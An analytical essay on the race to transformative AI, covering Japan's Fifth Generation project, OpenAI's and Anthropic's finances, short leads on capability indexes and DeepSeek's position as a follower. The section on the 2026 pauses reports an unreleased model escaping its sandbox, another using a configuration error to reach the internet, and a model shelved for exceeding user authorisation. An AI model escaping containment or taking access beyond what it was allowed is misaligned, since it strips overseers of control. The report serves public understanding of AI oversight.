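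These achievements fell far short of what the rest of the world had expected. The project's announcement had alarmed foreign governments and companies into starting their own programmes, including Alvey in Britain and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas. By June 1992 MITI was offering to give the software away. A New York Times story from that month, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. A committee that MITI had convened rated the work highly as research but thought companies could not commercialise it within a few years.

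### How ordinary computers overtook it

The parallel machine needed its own language and operating system, and nearly all the major software ran only on that machine. Meanwhile, ordinary computers kept improving. According to Kahaner's report, the number of components on a chip quadruples every three years, or a factor of about 100 over a ten-year project. ICOT's processors benefited from the same trend, but the makers of general-purpose chips could spread their design costs over far more customers.

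After the main project ended, ICOT spent two years adapting its software to standard machines. Uchida reports 2 million inferences per second on one commercial workstation and 3.7 million on another. Kahaner's figures imply about 0.2 million for one processor board of the special machine, so one workstation was as fast as 10 to 18 boards, depending on the model. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a board in a parallel machine also spends time coordinating with the others, but a customer in 1993 still had little reason to buy the special hardware.

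The project's method, logic programming, also fell behind, and AI research later moved to deep learning. A logic program can use only what someone has written into its rules and what follows from them, a limitation it shares with Cyc, the hand-built database that Hanson admired.

ICOT revised its plans as it went but never reconsidered its original commitment to logic programming. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains that staff drew up the detailed plan for each stage only at the end of the previous one, so that they could use what they had learned. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, nevertheless blames a framework better suited to industrial development than to basic research, with its duration, milestones and hardware fixed in advance. Both accounts seem right. When Prolog, the logic language ICOT started with, proved poorly suited to parallel work, Kazunori Ueda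 designed a replacement, but it was another logic language.

### The participants' defence

Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, pointed out that critics had first called it reckless and then complained when it fell short of the grand goals. Treleaven (1992) argued in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that MITI had no alternative when it chose logic, because neural networks were "a good seven years away".

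In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) rejected economic impact as a standard for judging basic research. He conceded that the project's economic impact was probably close to zero, which would make it a total failure by that standard, but he expected large benefits eventually. The project also trained people, and about 30 of its researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993.

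Shapiro (1992) was more critical, although he had shared the project's faith in logic programming and ICOT had studied one of his languages. He thought ICOT had reached its technological goals and shown that its approach was practical, but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives. He thought this was partly because ICOT had developed its applications in an artificial setting rather than among people who needed them.

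The defence is a good answer to the charge that the money was wasted. Furukawa correctly expected parallel computing to become common, and today's AI systems train on very large numbers of processors working together. But the large payoff that Bibel expected from logic programming has not appeared in frontier systems. ICOT hit its hardware target without building the kind of machine that turned out to be important, which matters for the question of who gets to a technology first.

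### When a state programme has the advantage

After inflation, Japan's programme cost only a few per cent of what the Manhattan Project did, so it is weak evidence of what a crash programme on the American scale could have achieved. More money would have bought more processors, and perhaps a parallel effort on neural networks if someone had proposed one, but it would not have shown MITI which method was right.

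| Condition | Manhattan Project | Fifth Generation | AI development now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the route known? | Mostly, by 1942 | No | Partly |
| Must someone pay a huge sum before there is any useful result? | Yes | No | Only for the largest systems |
| Is there private demand? | No | Yes, for computers in general | Yes, a great deal |
| Does secrecy help? | Yes, for a few years | No, ICOT published its work | Partly |
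| Are commercial substitutes improving fast? | No | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the hardest to judge for AI. Training larger models with more compute has produced better systems for over a decade, and this looks like laborious work that a state could pay for. But nobody can calculate how much compute transformative AI requires, or be sure that compute is enough. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) also cautions that very large training runs need preliminary experiments, which take time even when money is plentiful. Groves could deal with his uncertainty by funding every method on a short list, but in AI, as in Japan in 1982, the list might not include the method that works.

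Money gives a state less of an advantage than it did in 1942. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4% of American GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, would be about $122 billion a year. In mid-2025 they projected from existing trends that spending on AI hardware in the United States would average about $230 billion a year, even without a national project. Private companies can raise such sums because they can invest in AI in smaller steps. Construction took 89% of the money for the wartime diffusion plant, which would have been useless half-finished, whereas a half-finished data centre can already train a smaller model and serve customers whose fees help pay for the rest.

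A government could still do things that a company cannot. It could pool the compute that rival developers now hold separately, and it could order suppliers to serve the project first, as the Manhattan Project did. These powers might matter most for electricity. The training cluster in Berg and Ho's scenario needs 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and they think a government could use its powers to secure that much faster than usual.

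Secrecy is a weaker advantage than the history of the bomb might suggest. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of Congress and most of its own workers, but as Wellerstein points out, Soviet spies penetrated it deeply. One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Governments had been reluctant to commit because they might spend a fortune and get nothing, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima removed that doubt. Whenever AI companies release a better model, they likewise reveal that it is feasible. A secret state project could conceal its methods and trained models, but it would have trouble hiding its existence. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of well-known physicists had disappeared from the journals.

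A state AI project could avoid ICOT's hardware mistake by buying the same chips as everyone else and replacing them when better ones came out. The danger would be fixing the design of the model, or of a special-purpose chip, several years ahead while private developers kept experimenting. Berg and Ho assume that computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year. At that rate, hardware bought three years later would deliver more than twice as much computing power for the same money.

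An AGI project would differ from the Manhattan Project most clearly in its goal. The test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that the plutonium design worked. No test would show as clearly that AGI had been achieved, because experts disagree on its definition and a government would probably want military strength, economic growth and safety from it at the same time. In that respect, AGI resembles the energy programmes more than the bomb. Ord adds that the world was at war in the 1940s, that AI is not in itself a weapon, and that it may come from companies instead of competing national programmes.

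AI companies today are also in a different position from DuPont. DuPont had no atomic business to protect, and the government was asking it to make something nobody else wanted to buy. The current calls for an AGI Manhattan Project concern a product that several firms already develop and sell, and those firms already employ the researchers. A government that started from scratch would have to outbid them for staff while they kept improving their own systems, so it would be quicker to work through the firms or take control of them.

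## How OpenAI grew from a small laboratory into a large firm

The companies that a government would now have to work through are mostly young. OpenAI, the best known of them, opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with about ten founding staff. Eleven years later, it has tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. At each step, it changed its structure because the old one could not pay for something it needed.

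### From donors to investors

OpenAI (2015) argued in its founding statement that a laboratory that did not need a financial return could focus on benefiting humanity. Its backers included Altman, Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services. According to the press release in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Announced*, they committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

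That estimate was far too low. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that the most dramatic AI systems used the most compute, and had decided to grow much faster than planned. It expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Compute was the main constraint, but pay mattered too. As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shares to give its employees, while Google, which hired from the same small pool of researchers, could offer stock.

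OpenAI created a company called OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give staff a stake but capped the returns for both. VentureBeat reported that the first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. A $10 million investment could therefore return at most $1 billion. A cap that high would matter only if the company became one of the most valuable in history, which its founders thought might happen if it built AGI.

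Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, correctly called this a small sum compared with what OpenAI would need. Microsoft invested again in 2021, and in January 2023 it announced a further multi-year investment, reported in the press as $10 billion. It also built and ran the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, so from 2019 onwards the small laboratory was using a very large firm's infrastructure.

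OpenAI turned to products last, selling access to its GPT-3 language model from 2020 and releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Sales helped to pay for compute but also increased the need for it, because every answer to a customer uses some. Donations no longer raised enough money, and a capped return no longer satisfied investors who were putting in tens of billions of dollars. Some had reportedly won the right to take money back if OpenAI did not remove its non-profit controls by certain dates.

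In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap on investors' profits would be removed. He said it had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. That October OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and gave its investors ordinary shares. The non-profit continues as the OpenAI Foundation, which according to Fortune (2026) has promised to spend $25 billion on causes such as health research.

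Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. A federal jury rejected the case because he had sued too late (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether he was right. According to the same article, OpenAI has agreed to keep supplying its models to a coding tool owned by Musk's company SpaceX, which also develops the rival chatbot Grok. The deal meets one of the conditions on Hanson's list, that leads tend to be smaller when competitors buy inputs from each other.

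### Google had the key invention

Eight researchers at Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. This reverses the earlier hypothetical case, in which a small laboratory published a method and a large firm trained the important system.

Google had the staff, the money and its own AI chips, and by 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it did not release to the public. It launched a competing product only in 2023, after ChatGPT had become a worldwide success, and that April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind. The usual explanation is that a chatbot could damage Google's reputation if it made things up, and could draw people away from the search pages that carried its advertisements if it worked well. OpenAI had no such business to protect. It also put most of its effort into one bet, that language models would keep improving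 as they got larger, while Google's researchers were divided between two organisations with many projects each.

Google remained competitive despite its delay. Its Gemini 4 models had just achieved the best results on several tests when Anthropic released its own new models in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A start-up that had missed the same opportunity would probably have run out of money. Google could keep funding research from its search revenue and, once it had a good model, offer it to billions of existing users.

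These advantages aren't enough without good decisions. Meta, for example, is one of the four largest spenders on computing, but its Llama 4 model disappointed in 2025, and it had to build a new AI laboratory with a new leader.

### Anthropic repeats the pattern

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021 (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Anthropic grew even faster than OpenAI had. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026), then $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

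Anthropic also had to raise more money than any small laboratory could. It had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, though it still held most of that in cash. Its computing and infrastructure cost almost $9 billion in the first half of the year. That figure, which excludes salaries, is a fair indication of what it now costs to stay at the frontier.

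Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic still had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, a small fraction of the Manhattan Project's workforce. Its staff choose what to train, but like that project, it leaves much of the industrial work to other companies. It has promised to pay about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, to partners that include much larger companies such as Amazon and Google. Google therefore earns money from Anthropic even when Anthropic's models outperform Google's.

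Those suppliers don't direct Anthropic. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure in which business partners mostly hold non-voting stock. A company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders, and a separate trust with no financial interest chooses a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads these arrangements as leaving the founders in charge more or less indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. So the project is institutional in origin because of where its money and compute come from, but a small group still makes the decisions.

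The experience of the three companies suggests that small teams have their biggest advantage early on, when it matters most to pick an approach that others doubt and pursue it quickly, as OpenAI did with scale. The advantage of large firms grows as each new model costs more to train and serve, because these firms own chips and data centres and already have customers. A small team can still reach the frontier, but OpenAI and Anthropic both got there using a large firm's resources and then became large firms themselves, so neither is an example of a team that stayed small and kept up.

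### Where the money is

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a total of about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is nearly six times the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho calculated for a modern project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. The total slightly overstates spending on AI, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and some of the data centres do ordinary cloud work. Even so, these four firms control a large part of the world's computing capacity, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on renting it.

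The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to compare because the two firms report it differently. Anthropic has filed its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and can face legal penalties for misstating them. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from interviews and unnamed sources. It also uses annualised revenue, which combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. One busy month can raise that figure even if customers never spend the projected amount.

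*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Hindustan Times, has the latest estimate. That estimate conflicts with a late-September Axios report, and both stories rely on unnamed sources.

| Company and date | Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing | Revenue in one quarter |
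| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, via Axios | Annual recurring revenue |
| OpenAI, end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Its finance chief, in an interview | Annualised revenue |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources, via the Journal | Annualised revenue |

The $50 billion figure is more credible than Axios's, because the finance chief gave nearly the same number on the record. A quarter of it is $12.5 billion, so Anthropic was probably earning more than OpenAI by the autumn, though the two measures don't match exactly.

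OpenAI may soon face the same constraint it faced in 2019. It has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and its revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. It recently cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. It still reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it is in no immediate danger, but it based its commitments on expected growth, and growth stalled for two months.

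Anthropic is also financially vulnerable because five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. If investors stopped funding either company, the advantage would shift to firms like Google that can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leading model held it for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

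In some of those changes, a company overtook its own model. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes from one laboratory to another since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If the two counts use the same scores, at least five of the 17 changes were within a single company, so a firm's lead usually lasts longer than a single model's. Claude Fable 5 put Anthropic in the lead in June 2026 for the first time in over a year, according to ProPakistani.

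Fable 5 led by one point, 161 to 160. This gap may mean nothing, since Epoch AI fits all the scores together and they can shift slightly when new results arrive. Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular tests. The leader depends on the subject too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 but was three points behind it in software engineering.

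In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed a Google model to lead another widely used index, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test, which covers fields such as chip design and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the Anthropic and OpenAI models, which then had the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

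In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong cites figures showing that the top model's lead shrank from 26% to 6%, and infers that AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. He may be right, but percentages of an ECI score are a poor basis for that conclusion. Epoch set the scale by giving one model 130 points and another 150, so zero has no special meaning, and different values would have produced different percentages. It is better to measure the lead in time. The frontier has been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so Astra's two-point lead in September was equal to about seven weeks of progress.

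All this is evidence against a runaway project so far. If one developer had begun to pull away as Yudkowsky described, its models should have held the lead for longer and longer, and the gap behind them should have widened. Since GPT-4, no model has come close to holding the lead for a year. Epoch AI estimates that even open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average in 2026.

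But brief leads don't rule out a runaway project in the future, or one that has already begun in secret. The ECI covers only models that Epoch can test or for which others have published results. If a firm kept its best system for internal use, its score would reflect only its released models. At the recent pace, six months of hidden progress would add seven or eight ECI points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Firms use unreleased models in their own research, and if that work speeds up the next model, a private lead could grow while different firms kept taking the lead in the public rankings.

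A short lead can also become more valuable if growth speeds up. By the formula given earlier, a seven-week lead amounts to a factor of about 1.3 when capability doubles every four months, but 128 when it doubles every week. The history of the ECI covers only a period of much slower growth than that, so we can't use it to tell how quickly rivals would catch up during a fast takeoff.

### What the 2026 pauses did to the race

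OpenAI paused some of its frontier training twice in three months. In August, it paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training its most powerful models. Training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian report on the company's new system for shutting down models. Every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification, which presumably takes time to prepare.

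OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That is about as long as the median model stays at the top of the ECI, so one cancelled release can use up a typical lead. In the meantime, Google and Anthropic both released stronger models.

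GPT-6.2's scores show that OpenAI stayed in the leading group despite the delay. Sales have been disappointing since, but the Journal's sources mainly blamed the model's lacklustre reception, which might have been the same without the pause. The episode also gives an example of a hidden model, since GPT-6.1 existed inside OpenAI in September but was not included in any public ranking.

How far a pause sets a firm back depends on whether its rivals pause too. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has lost time. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that, according to its prospectus, Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't slow down for long on its own, and that it thinks it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems come to improve their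 successors. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that superintelligence was arriving and asked the whole industry to change course. Wang had not offered to slow Meta down, as the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out, according to Common Dreams.

A company that is a year ahead could spend three months on testing and still finish first. A company that is seven weeks ahead has to choose between that testing and its lead, unless it can persuade the others to wait. The pauses of 2026 came after incidents and were short enough for OpenAI to recover from, so they are weak evidence about what a developer would do if it believed that the next training run would produce transformative AI.

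### Forecasting the winner

Amodei told Fortune in late 2025 that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's, a forecast that Fortune (2026) later called prophetic. The revenue figures for the autumn suggest that he was right, but the firm with the highest revenue need not be the one that trains the decisive system.

Betting markets on the leading developer tend to have the same limitation. Polymarket, a betting site, has run contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month, and settles them by which company tops a public leaderboard based on users' votes. That rule is clear, but it excludes unreleased models and favours whichever company launched most recently. With leads this short, a trader could predict next month's winner from the release calendar and learn almost nothing about who will reach transformative AI first.

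Anyone running a market on that question would have to choose among the competing definitions of "first" and would need a way to detect a system that its developer kept secret.

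## DeepSeek as a small laboratory near the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier using a large firm's computers, but DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, appeared to have got close without relying on a large firm's. By DeepSeek's own measurements, its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at under $6 million. If that were the whole cost, many organisations could afford to compete for transformative AI.

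### A hedge fund's laboratory

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He had co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses computer models to choose investments, and High-Flyer funded the laboratory. According to press reports in early 2025, DeepSeek had fewer than 200 staff, many of them recent graduates of Chinese universities.

DeepSeek was small but well resourced. High-Flyer had reportedly collected about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US government restricted their sale to China in October 2022. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes an interview in which Liang said that the problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

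DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the export rules. Slow connections are a serious handicap because chips training a model together constantly exchange results. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data was in transit, which hid most of the delay.

### What the $5.6 million covers

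DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the cost into three stages. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

With 2,048 chips, this comes to about 57 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total covers only two months' use of the chips. Buying them would have cost far more, perhaps $60 million at an assumed $30,000 per chip including networking. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs. The total also omits salaries and the cost of developing R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model from which V3 learned during its final tuning.

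The reported hours are plausible, though some people doubted them. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Six times 37 billion parameters times 14.8 trillion tokens is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. To finish in the reported time, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different calculation to predict about 2.5 million hours, and concludes that DeepSeek did not escape the usual relationship between a model's size and its cost.

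Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better than V3, took 30.84 million hours on faster chips, or 11 times as many. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, took only 2.1 million H100 hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). OpenAI released it in the same week of August 2025 as GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on the ECI and, by a speculative Epoch estimate, used about 13 times as much compute. So a leading developer can also train a model with this little compute if it accepts one that trails its best.

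### Why following costs less than leading

A leader has to find out which ideas work, and most don't. Suppose there are ten plausible methods, each costs $20 million to test at a useful scale, and only one works. A laboratory that tries them in random order spends an average of $110 million to find the right one. If it publishes the answer, a follower spends $20 million.

DeepSeek has saved a lot of money by building on published research. Google researchers published the transformer and much of the early work on mixtures of experts. The V4 models use Muon, a training algorithm that other researchers published in 2024 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI then tested on large models. DeepSeek has also made discoveries of its own, such as a way to compress the working memory a model needs while it reads, and its rivals can use these for free. Releasing a model can help rivals even if the method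 behind it is unpublished. OpenAI kept most details of its reasoning model o1 secret, but its release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published R1 about four months later.

The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and it scored 126 on the ECI. Twenty-one months later, V3 scored 133 with less than a sixth of the compute. This implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 halved at least every eight months or so, though the calculation rests on only two models and an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute. At that rate, a follower four months behind the leader needs only about 30% less compute. The decline therefore explains why many more developers can now train a model like GPT-4, but it doesn't explain how a laboratory with a fraction of the leader's compute keeps up.

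Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", could explain more of it. The developer can use its own models as teachers. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then had a single student write answers and adjust them towards what the specialists would have written. A developer can also use a rival's model as the teacher by sending it enough questions and keeping the replies. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this, but public evidence does not establish how much DeepSeek's models gained from it.

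Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, argues that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, replaces part of an expensive process of discovery with cheaper learning. It thinks distillation mainly helps a laboratory get from a good model to a nearly leading one, and it also credits Chinese laboratories for their researchers and engineering. A laboratory can't distil a model that its owner keeps in-house. Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others. When British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it was far behind the leading US models at attacking software, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason.

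### From V4 to V4.1

DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models in April 2026. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of six, its main training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. That is three times as many as V3 but less than half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which was then three years old. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, puts the model about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

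High-Flyer's money no longer seemed enough. DeepSeek was looking for at least $300 million in its first outside fundraising, according to Qu's *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*. The company had also delayed a major update several times while its Chinese competitors kept releasing new models.

In September DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash, a model about a third of V4-Pro's size that did better on its benchmarks, and began to retire V4-Pro. The day after the launch, Franzen (2026) reported for VentureBeat that early outside evidence pointed more to good value for money than to a lead in capability. The evidence for a newer model is weaker. A user's article on 凤凰网, *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), claimed on 8 November that DeepSeek was quietly testing V4.1-Pro, because the model behind the V4-Pro name had gone from 24 to 32 passes on one developer's 50 private tasks. The developer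 may have been testing V4.1-Flash, since DeepSeek had announced that it would redirect V4-Pro requests to that model from mid-September.

By then, other Chinese companies had overtaken DeepSeek. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

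### How far behind?

Epoch AI's four-month lag covers open-weight models from all developers. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is generous, since an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resamplings of the scores. If Epoch requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

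Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro eight months behind. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as good as models that were two months old. CAISI's own list of tests included some that were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test, the scores were 97% and 100%. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but its estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because it fixed its list of tests in advance.

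*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models four months older and V4-Pro matched one five months older. The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. In one 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been the best of its time. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them, but they test long, self-directed work, which is closer to what transformative AI would have to do.

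AISI warns that its result can't be extended to other skills, or used to predict whether open models will match the large jump closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on its own cyber index, which doesn't suggest the gap is closing quickly.

All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. If the next step depends on compute that the follower can't get, a follower four months behind could take several years to reach that level.

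### What the Chinese state provides

Private companies build most of China's leading models, and they compete hard with each other. The state helps pay for what they need. In 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors put 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into the third phase of a fund for the chip industry. An AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) followed in January 2025. That fund is smaller than the amount Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A national programme has been building data-centre hubs since 2022, many of them in western provinces with cheap electricity, and some cities subsidise computing time for start-ups. Local government funds have also invested in Z.ai. In return, companies accept a good deal of state control. Since August 2023, developers of public chatbots have had to register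 them and pass a security assessment that covers political content.

There is some evidence for a central Chinese AGI programme. The government's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with state backing. Both fully governmental projects in the 2020 survey of AGI projects were Chinese. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping in early 2025, so the leadership knows about DeepSeek.

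The public evidence on China fits an industrial policy much better than a centrally run race to AGI. A programme like the Manhattan Project would presumably gather the country's scarce chips and best researchers in one place and stop the researchers from publishing. In 2026 China's chips and researchers were still spread over several rival companies, which gave away their models and described their methods in detail. DeepSeek had to seek $300 million from investors, a trivial amount for a state that had made AGI its top priority. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about getting industry and public services to use AI. A secret project could exist alongside these efforts, but it would have to compete for the same chips.

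### The effect of export controls

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites V3 as proof that export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. That is true, but it is a modest claim. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the US government banned them too in October 2023, so V3 is weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done under a complete ban.

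The controls probably do more to limit how much a laboratory can try. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With less compute, a laboratory can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the controls, since Chinese companies also have less money.

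The Chinese government has also restricted purchases, because it wants a domestic chip industry. Disagreements on both sides have held up shipments of Nvidia's H200, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*. V4 runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and DeepSeek checked one of its main efficiency techniques on them. Running a finished model is much easier than training one, though, so this doesn't establish that China can train frontier models without Nvidia.

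### Could a follower finish first?

So far, DeepSeek has followed the leading laboratories quickly but has not overtaken them. Every model to top the ECI since 2023 has been American. The savings from following depend on another laboratory being ahead, and a laboratory that overtook the leaders would have to start paying for its own failed experiments.

A small laboratory might still produce transformative AI first if what was missing was an idea. DeepSeek's researchers have had good ideas, but they publish them, and a firm with ten times the compute can then apply them on a larger scale. To be first this way, DeepSeek would need to find a decisive idea, keep it secret and afford to use it.

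DeepSeek could also be first if the leaders stopped. A pause of six to eight months by all the American developers would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up, provided they could close the last of the gap without newer models to learn from. If a leader kept its best model private but went on working, the gap would instead widen unseen, because followers could not learn from that model.

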